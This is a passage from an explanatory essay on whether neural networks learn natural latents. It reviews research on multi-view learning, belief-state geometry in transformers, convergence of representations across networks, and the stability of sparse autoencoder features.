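The content is a mediator between the two views only if their styles are independent given the content. This would be true if each view drew its style afresh, as when the friend copies the green lines and adds new purple ones. But an altered image usually keeps some of the original's style, as if the friend had copied the whole picture and shifted the purple lines slightly. Suppose a style variable is normally distributed given the content, and the alteration adds independent noise with the same variance. The two views then share half a bit of information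 about that variable beyond what the content provides. If the variable sometimes stays exactly the same, the mediation error is infinite, because the two views then match to infinitely many digits. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that their setting doesn't satisfy independence assumptions of this kind.

Even when the content doesn't mediate between the views, it is still a redund, so every latent that does mediate between them must contain it.

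### How well the theorem holds up in practice

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic data with five content variables and five style variables. They measured how well the network's output predicted each group using R², the share of the variance that a prediction explains. For content, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four settings. For style, it was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and every style variable changed. It rose to 0.80 when style depended on content, but some increase is expected in that case because content partly predicts style. In a setting where the style variables depended only on one another, R² for style was 0.37. Some style information probably leaked into the output there, since content couldn't be used to predict style.

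The number of outputs also affected what the network learned. It learned a mixture of content variables if it had too few outputs, and it used any spare outputs to encode style because this increased the entropy.

The researchers then rendered images of seven kinds of object, including teapots and hares, under coloured spotlights. They made pairs of views either by changing hidden variables and rendering the scene again or by editing the finished image, as people do in practice. The table shows how well they could recover three of the variables from the network's output, where 1 is a perfect score.

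| How the views differed | Kind of object | Object colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene rendered again with new colours | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colours distorted in the image | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops with distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Image rotated | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

None of these changes alters the kind of object, so the kind of object should always count as content. With small crops alone, the network learned the background colour and almost nothing about the object. When the researchers also distorted the colours, it learned the kind of object perfectly. The crops therefore did share information about the object, but the network had not learned it while an easier clue was available. This is evidence against the idea that training for robustness produces the largest redund, because the network learned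 a much smaller one than it could have.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because the kind of object is a discrete variable. Altering an image can also change several hidden variables together or create new ones. For example, distorting the colours produces richer combinations of colours than the original scenes contained. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the choice of alterations implicitly determines what counts as content, much as the choice of observables determines what counts as a natural latent.

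With more than two views, different groups of views can share different things, just as only two of the three boxes of doughnuts had the same ratio of flavours. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao et al., 2023) extended the theory to this case. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), its main result is that contrastive learning can recover what any subset of the views shares, up to a smooth invertible relabelling. This resembles condensation, which also assigns latents to groups of observables. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues trained encoders on two images and a text, and learned the shared variables for several groups of views at once. They specified which variables each group shared, but relaxed this requirement in a further test.

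### The least you need to remember

Language models train on a different task, which is to predict the next token from the tokens before it. *Computational mechanics*, a theory that began with the study of prediction in chaotic systems, describes the least they need to remember. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

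The past determines the causal state S, and once you know S, the rest of the past doesn't help you predict the future, so S mediates between past and future. It is the smallest summary of the past that does so, because any summary that merged two causal states would give the wrong probabilities for at least one of them.

Redundancy is a different matter. The past determines S exactly, but the future may not. Since S contains all the information that past and future share, its redundancy error given the future is

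H(S | future) = H(S) − I(past; future)

The error is the amount of information you have to remember minus the amount that past and future share. The stochastic version of redundancy has the same error, because the past removes all the uncertainty about S that remains once the future is known.

The error is sometimes zero. For example, suppose a sequence repeats the pattern of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The causal state is the current position in the pattern. You could work it out from any long stretch before or after the present, so it is a natural latent. The error is large for a coin of unknown bias, where the causal state is the number of heads so far.

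### Belief states in transformers

In *hidden Markov processes*, a system moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the rules still has to infer the current state from the tokens. The observer's *belief state* is a list η of the probabilities of the hidden states, and each new token x changes it by Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to another while emitting x, and 1 is a column of ones used to make the new probabilities add up to one. For the smallest model of a process, the belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states.

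In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes and looked for belief states in their activations. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional final activations that closely reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

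This could have been a by-product of predicting the next token, because different beliefs in Mess3 lead to different next-token predictions. The researchers therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that records whether the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but not for later ones. Distances between beliefs in the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions, so the network had kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens. This time the researchers could recover the beliefs only by combining the activations of all the layers.

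The two processes differ in how close their causal states come to being natural latents. In the process with three-bit groups, a long stretch of tokens on either side of the present reveals the current position in the group and the value of any earlier bit that still matters, so the causal state is a natural latent when there are enough tokens on both sides.

In Mess3, the hidden state mediates between past and future. It has only three values, so past and future share at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. But the belief state can take infinitely many values. If you rounded the beliefs so that they had an entropy of ten bits, at least 8.4 of those bits could not be recovered from the future. A network that reproduces the fractal of belief states has therefore learned a mediator that is far from redundant.

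Such a network could still serve as Bob in the translation theorem, because his latents only have to mediate. The experiments are better evidence that Bob's latents mediate than that networks learn natural latents. But they don't measure the mediation error. A high R² means the regression recovers beliefs accurately on average, but a small inaccuracy in a belief could still matter a great deal for predicting a rare future.

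Shai and colleagues used processes with only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect the full set of beliefs to need more dimensions than a network has, so a network would have to compress them. They didn't test whether the networks used the beliefs they represented, or how the networks updated those beliefs. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), proposes an updating algorithm based on attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens.

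### Separate beliefs and larger models

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two agents that respond to each other's actions. If the agents' starting states are independent, an observer's joint belief always splits into one belief about each agent. A network can then store the two beliefs separately instead of a probability for every combination. For two agents with three hidden states each and three possible actions, this reduces the number of dimensions from 26 to 10.

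The transformers stored the beliefs about each agent in a different subspace of their activations, with an R² of at least 0.992 for each agent. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those implied by the new belief, so the network was using the representation. The method did not work for every process the researchers tried.

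The two conditions for a natural latent can't single out one way of dividing information into features, but training favoured one here, probably because it took up less space. However, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as two interacting agents, so such a description doesn't show that two agents produced the data. Merging some of the tokens can also remove the advantage of storing the beliefs separately.

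These networks had already trained on the process they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary language models form belief states for a process they first meet in a prompt. They prompted six open models, with up to nine billion parameters, with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes. They had designed 30 of these processes, so the models are unlikely to have seen those before. The models had to work out the rules of each process as well as its current state.

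After 15,000 letters, the researchers could recover the belief states from the activations by linear regression. The R² in the best layer ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process, and was extremely low when the regression targets were shuffled or random beliefs. The researchers also edited the part of the activations that encoded the belief. Inserting a suitable belief left the models' predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse.

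The evidence is weaker than it appears from the R² values, for two reasons. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. Also, one of the largest models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only as accurately as a simple predictor that uses the last three to five letters. The model's activations contained more information about the process than its predictions reflected.

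### When two networks must arrange information alike

Two networks that encode the same beliefs could still arrange them differently. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a proof that in one simplified case they won't. The theorem comes from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) and concerns *deep linear networks*, which do nothing except multiply their input by one matrix after another:

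output = Mᴼ W_D ⋯ W₁ Mᴵ x

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ to W_D. The outer matrices Mᴼ and Mᴵ are fixed and invertible, and stand for the rest of a larger network. Two networks may have different outer matrices, depths and widths, and may receive different views of the data, Z_A x and Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible. But they must learn the same labels, y = Vx + noise. The theorem is that every trained layer of one network then represents the data in the same way as every trained layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale.

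This is surprising because nearly all the solutions that fit the data perfectly lack this property. If you multiply one layer by any invertible matrix T and the next by its inverse, the output doesn't change, but the representation between them does. The tie-breaker is *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using random samples of the data. It behaves approximately as if it were minimising

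E[ℓ] + η E‖∇ℓ‖²

where ℓ is the error on one example, ∇ℓ is its gradient and η is the step size. Changing T makes the gradients of one layer smaller and those of the next layer larger. The penalty is lowest when the two are in balance, and this fixes everything about the representation except its rotation. The balanced solution depends on the labels, the noise and the spread of x, but not on the view or the outer matrices. The proof covers the minimum of this approximate objective and doesn't show that training always reaches it.

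Matching up to rotation is a much stronger kind of agreement than natural latents guarantee, because two natural latents may differ by any relabelling. But the networks agree because they learned the same labels with the same kind of training, not because their representations meet the conditions for a natural latent. You can compute x from either view, so x itself is an exact natural latent over the two views. The networks keep only the part of x that the labels depend on, which could be very little. If it is less than the whole of x, their shared representation is a redund but not a mediator.

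Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break the result:

- *Weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights, spreads the job of undoing the view across all the layers, so the hidden layers still depend on which view the network saw.
- With infinitely small training steps, the gradient penalty disappears and the representation depends on the network's starting weights.
- If the two networks learn differently transformed labels, their representations differ too, although nobody had tested this prediction.
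- A network may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one.
- Each view may contain features that the other lacks, and the labels may depend on them.
- The matching solution may lie where the error changes too sharply for the step size, so training can't settle there.

The proof also requires the errors left after training to be independent of the input. This condition fails if the labels are a general nonlinear function of the input, as in most real tasks. Large trained models also match one another far less closely than these linear networks do.

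## Measurements on networks trained on real data

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that measures both mediation and redundancy errors in a network trained on real data, either for its activations or for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The search may have missed a study that uses different terms, because several fields have their own names for these quantities. Without such a study, all the evidence about these networks is indirect.

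The condensation trial in *Elementary Condensation* comes closest to testing whether features are natural latents. Its scores reflect both kinds of error, but they apply to a whole system of latents, so they don't show whether any single feature is a natural latent.

Two other studies measure redundancy among neurons. *Shannon observables* (2025) analyses an autoencoder trained on photographs of faces. It treats each activation in a layer as a separate source of information about the image and calculates how much the sources overlap. The overlap grew with the width of the network's narrowest layer. *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) tests how well a trained predictor can predict the activations of individual neurons in an image encoder. Neither measure tests for mediation. Both studies use neurons as the observables, so redundancy means that several neurons carry the same information.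 A network could meet this condition by copying the brightness of one pixel to a hundred neurons, even if no other part of the picture revealed that brightness.

### Comparing whole representations

Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of grafting and merging networks as evidence that separately trained networks converge. They also cite a 2024 study in which Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations approach a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or sound.

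Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision network processed the pictures and a language network processed the captions. For each item i, they listed the k items whose activations were closest to it in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and measured how much the two lists overlapped:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score is 1 if the lists always match. The test used k = 10, for which unrelated networks would score about 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with the vision network DINOv2 and the language network OpenLlama and reported a score of 0.135, so on average the two networks agreed on between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours.

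This design comes closer than most to testing redundancy over parts of the world, because one network receives only the picture and the other only the caption. Any information their representations share must be recoverable from the picture alone and from the caption alone. When two vision networks process the same picture, shared information shows only that both retained something from it, which is redundancy over networks. Neither design measures mediation, which would require checking whether the picture and its caption are independent given the shared information.

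Another common measure is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. For each network, you calculate the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs and arrange the results in a table, K. After centring the tables, you compare them entry by entry:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖)

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures without being more alike. One reason is that greater width can raise the score even for unrelated networks. If two unrelated networks each have d independent random activations, their expected CKA on n inputs is about d / (n + d), which is 0.5 for 1,024 activations and 1,024 inputs.

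The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs. If the scores of unrelated pairs varied independently around an average, the best of 768 would typically be about three standard deviations above that average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

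Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and recalculating the score each time. They counted a score as similarity only if it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. If the original score was the best of many layer pairs, they also took the best of the same pairs after each shuffle. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. Different networks still placed the same items close together, but the distances between those items differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the weaker hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

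*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the surviving measures differ from the others in both scale and what they compare. CKA compares how similar items are, whereas the neighbour score compares only which items are neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues doubted that the surviving agreement was local. Among 1,024 varied pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, and two networks can agree on them because the set contains nothing closer. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. Their example of the mismatch is a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision network might find another car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

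Pairs of networks that both processed images, or both processed text, did not show this drop. Agreement between images and text held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not close the gap. Better language models tended to match vision networks more closely, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

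A low score doesn't rule out a shared natural latent. Suppose both networks represent which of 100 equally common categories a picture belongs to, and each also represents details the other lacks. Suppose also that items in the same category are always closer together than items in different ones. If each category has 11 items, every item has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, and the score is 1. If each category has 11,000 items, the nearest neighbours depend on the details that the networks don't share, and the expected score is about 0.001. In both cases, if the picture and caption are independent given the category, the category is an exact natural latent of 6.6 bits. The results from Koepke and colleagues are therefore evidence against whole representations coinciding, but they are compatible with the networks sharing a smaller part of their representations.

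Conversely, two networks could carry identical information but give inputs completely different neighbours, because one network could scramble its codes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) orders criteria for agreement by strength. Equal information in bits doesn't fit neatly into such an order because it ignores distance.

### Translating between representations

Some researchers instead try to convert one network's activations into another's. Koepke and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Merullo and colleagues, who learned a linear map between a vision network and a language model, and a 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, who mapped between separately trained image–text models using only a rotation or reflection.

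A linear match is stronger evidence than equal information in one respect, because it shows that the two networks arrange the information similarly. The translation theorem guarantees only that some function exists, which may be hard to find, whereas a linear map is easy to find and apply.

In another respect a linear match is weaker, because researchers usually judge it by the variance it explains, and directions with little variance can still carry information. Suppose two networks share a coordinate with a variance of 1, and the second network also records an unrelated yes-or-no fact as +0.1 or −0.1. A linear map from the first network explains 99% of the variance in the second, but its output contains no information about that fact. If the fact is part of what connects two halves of the input, the shared coordinate can't mediate between them.

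Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding spaces, the sets of vectors that different models use to represent inputs, without any paired examples. Their method relies on *cycle consistency*, the condition that translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original. This condition isn't enough alone, since a translation could swap "cat" and "dog" and then swap them back. The correct match must also depend on the shape of the two sets of vectors. If such a translation works, it addresses a weakness of the theorem, because finding it doesn't require knowing which vectors correspond. But Koepke and colleagues object that results of this kind come from restricted settings and do not scale to realistic collections of images and text. Unpaired translation also tests agreement between networks and doesn't measure mediation or redundancy over parts of an input.

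Successful grafting is even weaker evidence that two networks represent things alike. Koepke et al. cite two 2025 studies (Smith et al. and Kumar et al.) in which networks continued to agree in function although their internal representations were misaligned. Similarly, Alice and Bob can make the same predictions from different latents.

### Finding the same feature twice

If sparse autoencoders found the features a network uses, you would expect two of them trained on the same activations to find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

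The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the entries of two dictionaries one-to-one and maximizes their average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An autoencoder has one set of directions for reading activations and another for reconstructing them. Paulo and Belrose counted two entries as shared if the algorithm paired them under both sets, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

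By this definition, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries per dictionary, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then compared nine autoencoders for Pythia and found that about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

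Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They compared only the directions used for reconstruction, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of entries were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These dictionaries were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, which may explain part of the difference in results, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

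The type of autoencoder made a large difference. The original ReLU type penalises the total strength of the active entries. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each entry. The table shows some of the results from Gerasimov and colleagues.

| Type | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
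|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The network and its training data are the same in every row, so these differences come from the autoencoders. More training reduced the unstable share of the main TopK type to about 8% after ten billion tokens.

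A match in direction is also weak evidence of how much uncertainty one entry leaves about the other. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched entries can be active on noticeably different inputs. Suppose each is active on 1% of tokens, and 70% of the tokens that activate one also activate the other. Knowing whether one is active then leaves 0.038 bits of uncertainty about whether the other is, which is nearly half of its entropy of 0.081 bits.

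### A shared space with different axes

Even a complete failure to match entries wouldn't show that the two dictionaries carried different information. Three yes-or-no features can be described in 840 equally informative ways, and two autoencoders could learn different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a similar effect by comparing the subspaces spanned by the unstable entries. The most important directions in one dictionary's unstable subspace closely approximated the corresponding subspaces in other dictionaries, although the individual entries did not match. A classifier trained to recognise unstable entries in one dictionary worked almost as well on another.

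They reproduced this effect in synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Separate autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but the twenty in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 25% because the autoencoders divided up the plane in different ways.

The subspaces in GPT-2 are much larger than a plane. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable entries had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so some overlap is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable entry in a real model arises this way.

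Removing unstable entries also harmed the network's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their being active less often. A language model's explanations of the entries mentioned substrings 39% of the time for unstable entries and 11% of the time for stable ones. Stable entries more often represented phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings.

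A broad topic is more likely than a fragment of a word to appear in two separate passages, so stable entries may include better candidates for natural latents. But none of these experiments tests whether a feature can be recovered from separate parts of a text. All the dictionaries describe the same activations, so comparing them tests whether the method gives a unique answer. It does not test mediation or redundancy over parts of the world.

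### Matching features across networks

Comparing features from separately trained networks is a better test of whether Alice and Bob share a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found corresponding autoencoder features in language models with different architectures. Koepke and colleagues cite "Rosetta Neurons", a 2023 study in which Dravid and colleagues found neurons for similar visual concepts in vision networks with different architectures, tasks and training data.

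Feature directions in two networks can't be compared directly, because each network has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions. One solution is to give both networks the same inputs and compare when their features are active. A strong match would show that the feature is redundant over the networks. Showing redundancy over halves of a text would require giving each network a different half.

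A *universal sparse autoencoder* matches features during training by learning one dictionary for several networks. In the ideal case, you could calculate the feature strengths from any one network's activations and use them to reconstruct the activations of all the others. Such features would be redundant over the networks, and if the reconstructions left out only independent errors, the features would also mediate between the networks. But the input already determines every network's activations, so features could meet both conditions even if they describe details that appear in only one part of the input. Training also rewards shared features, so finding them is less surprising than finding matches between dictionaries trained separately.

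### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders find units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for a layer of GPT-2, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

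One test of completeness was to insert entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An entry that improved the reconstruction of activations probably carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsened it probably duplicated information already there. Entries that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary tended to improve reconstruction. Of the 1,536 entries in one larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary. One of the 657 represented the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger dictionary's.

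Reconstruction error is only indirect evidence about mediation. Even if a network's activations mediate perfectly between two halves of a text, a dictionary that omits some of their information may not. It could still mediate if the missing information concerns only one half. Reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it measures how much of the activations the dictionary misses, whether or not the missing part connects the halves.

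Leask and colleagues tested divisibility by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary itself. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four directions from a new dictionary of 2,304. An entry for Albert Einstein split into components for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E, among others. The smaller dictionary explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. Given descriptions of an entry's components, a language model picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

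Sometimes a larger dictionary divides a broad entry into narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. The broad entry could pass a redundancy test that the narrower ones fail, because either half of a document might show that it contains base64, while only one token shows whether a particular character is a digit.

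Absorption, as when an entry for trees is inactive on firs, can also make a broad entry look less redundant than the concept it represents. But it probably isn't the main reason dictionaries differ between random seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training makes absorption worse but makes the dictionaries more alike.

Splitting makes single dictionary entries poor evidence, so a researcher who found that an entry met the conditions would still have to report the dictionary's size and check whether the result held at other sizes. Splitting is not evidence against natural latents themselves, because the two conditions don't favour one way of dividing the same information over another.

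### Curved structures

A network may represent the values of a continuously varying concept along a curve or surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) found such curves or surfaces in one layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for concepts including temperature, age, colour and the days of the week. Moving the activations from the average for one day towards the average for the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve or surface.

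An autoencoder with straight directions can represent a curve in several ways. A small group of entries can act as coordinates for every point, which Bhalla and colleagues call *compact capture*. Formally, there must be a small fixed set of entries S such that, for every point x on the curve,

‖x − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ δ

where the sum runs over the entries in S and δ is a small permitted error. Alternatively, each entry can cover one short stretch of the curve, which they call *shattering*. In between is *dilution*, where many partly overlapping entries cover the curve.

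Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens and found dilution. Adding entries kept improving the reconstructions of the curves, well beyond the number of dimensions that the curves occupied. For calendar years, some entries were active for years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the work, gives the example of temperature, where one entry was active for cold weather and its effects and another for extreme heat.

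Suppose temperature has eight equally likely levels, you can work out the level from either half of a text, and the halves have nothing else in common. Temperature is then an exact natural latent of three bits. If an autoencoder has one entry for each level, every entry is perfectly redundant, but each contains only 0.54 bits and leaves 2.46 bits of the shared information unexplained. Together, the eight entries contain all three bits. A test of single entries would therefore find redundancy without mediation, even though the network represents the whole natural latent.

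To find which entries belong together, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an *Ising model*, a formula from the physics of magnets, to the patterns of active and inactive entries:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if entry i is active and −1 if it is not, hᵢ reflects how often entry i is active, and Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between entries i and j after accounting for all the others. Strong links, positive or negative, suggested that two entries represented the same structure. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

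These links involve conditional dependence between entries computed from the same activations. Mediation concerns separate parts of the input, so the links don't measure it. For the same reason, a low Jᵢⱼ doesn't show that the other entries form a good latent for anything outside the network.

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that autoencoders trained with different random seeds differ because they can divide the same curve at different points and reconstruct it equally well. This fits the finding that unstable entries occupy similar subspaces. Their tests also exposed a weakness in matching entries by direction, because the angle between two entries poorly predicted whether they belonged to the same curve.

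### Shared data and shared architecture

Networks might agree because they trained on similar data with similar methods, rather than because the world contains natural latents. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence to the data, the scale of the networks and the training objective. The random starting weights can also affect agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same random seed, and they suspect this helped another group match features between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) likewise attributes the apparent stability of another type of autoencoder to shared starting weights.

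Architecture alone can't explain the stable features in GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations for some of the random network's features were still convincing, so a feature that people can describe isn't necessarily one that training produced. This experiment doesn't show that a second trained network would have the same stable features, because all 96 dictionaries in the main experiment came from a single trained GPT-2.

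Vision and language networks provide a better test because one learns from pixels and the other from words. Their agreement on broad categories is hard to attribute to identical training data, though it could still come from the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions. Networks trained on the same kind of data agreed more closely and in more detail. This would be expected if data drives convergence, but also if networks learn natural latents, because two photographs can both show a car's pose while a caption may not mention it.

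Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, who found that alignment depends on how similar the two kinds of data are and how much information they share. This fits the redundancy condition, since the networks' representations can match only on information present in both inputs. It less easily explains why richer captions failed to produce detailed agreement. The language network may not have represented the added details, or it may have represented them while the similarities between its representations depended on something else. To tell these apart, you would have to choose a fact that appears in both the picture and the caption, such as the car's pose, and measure how much uncertainty about it remains given each network's activations.
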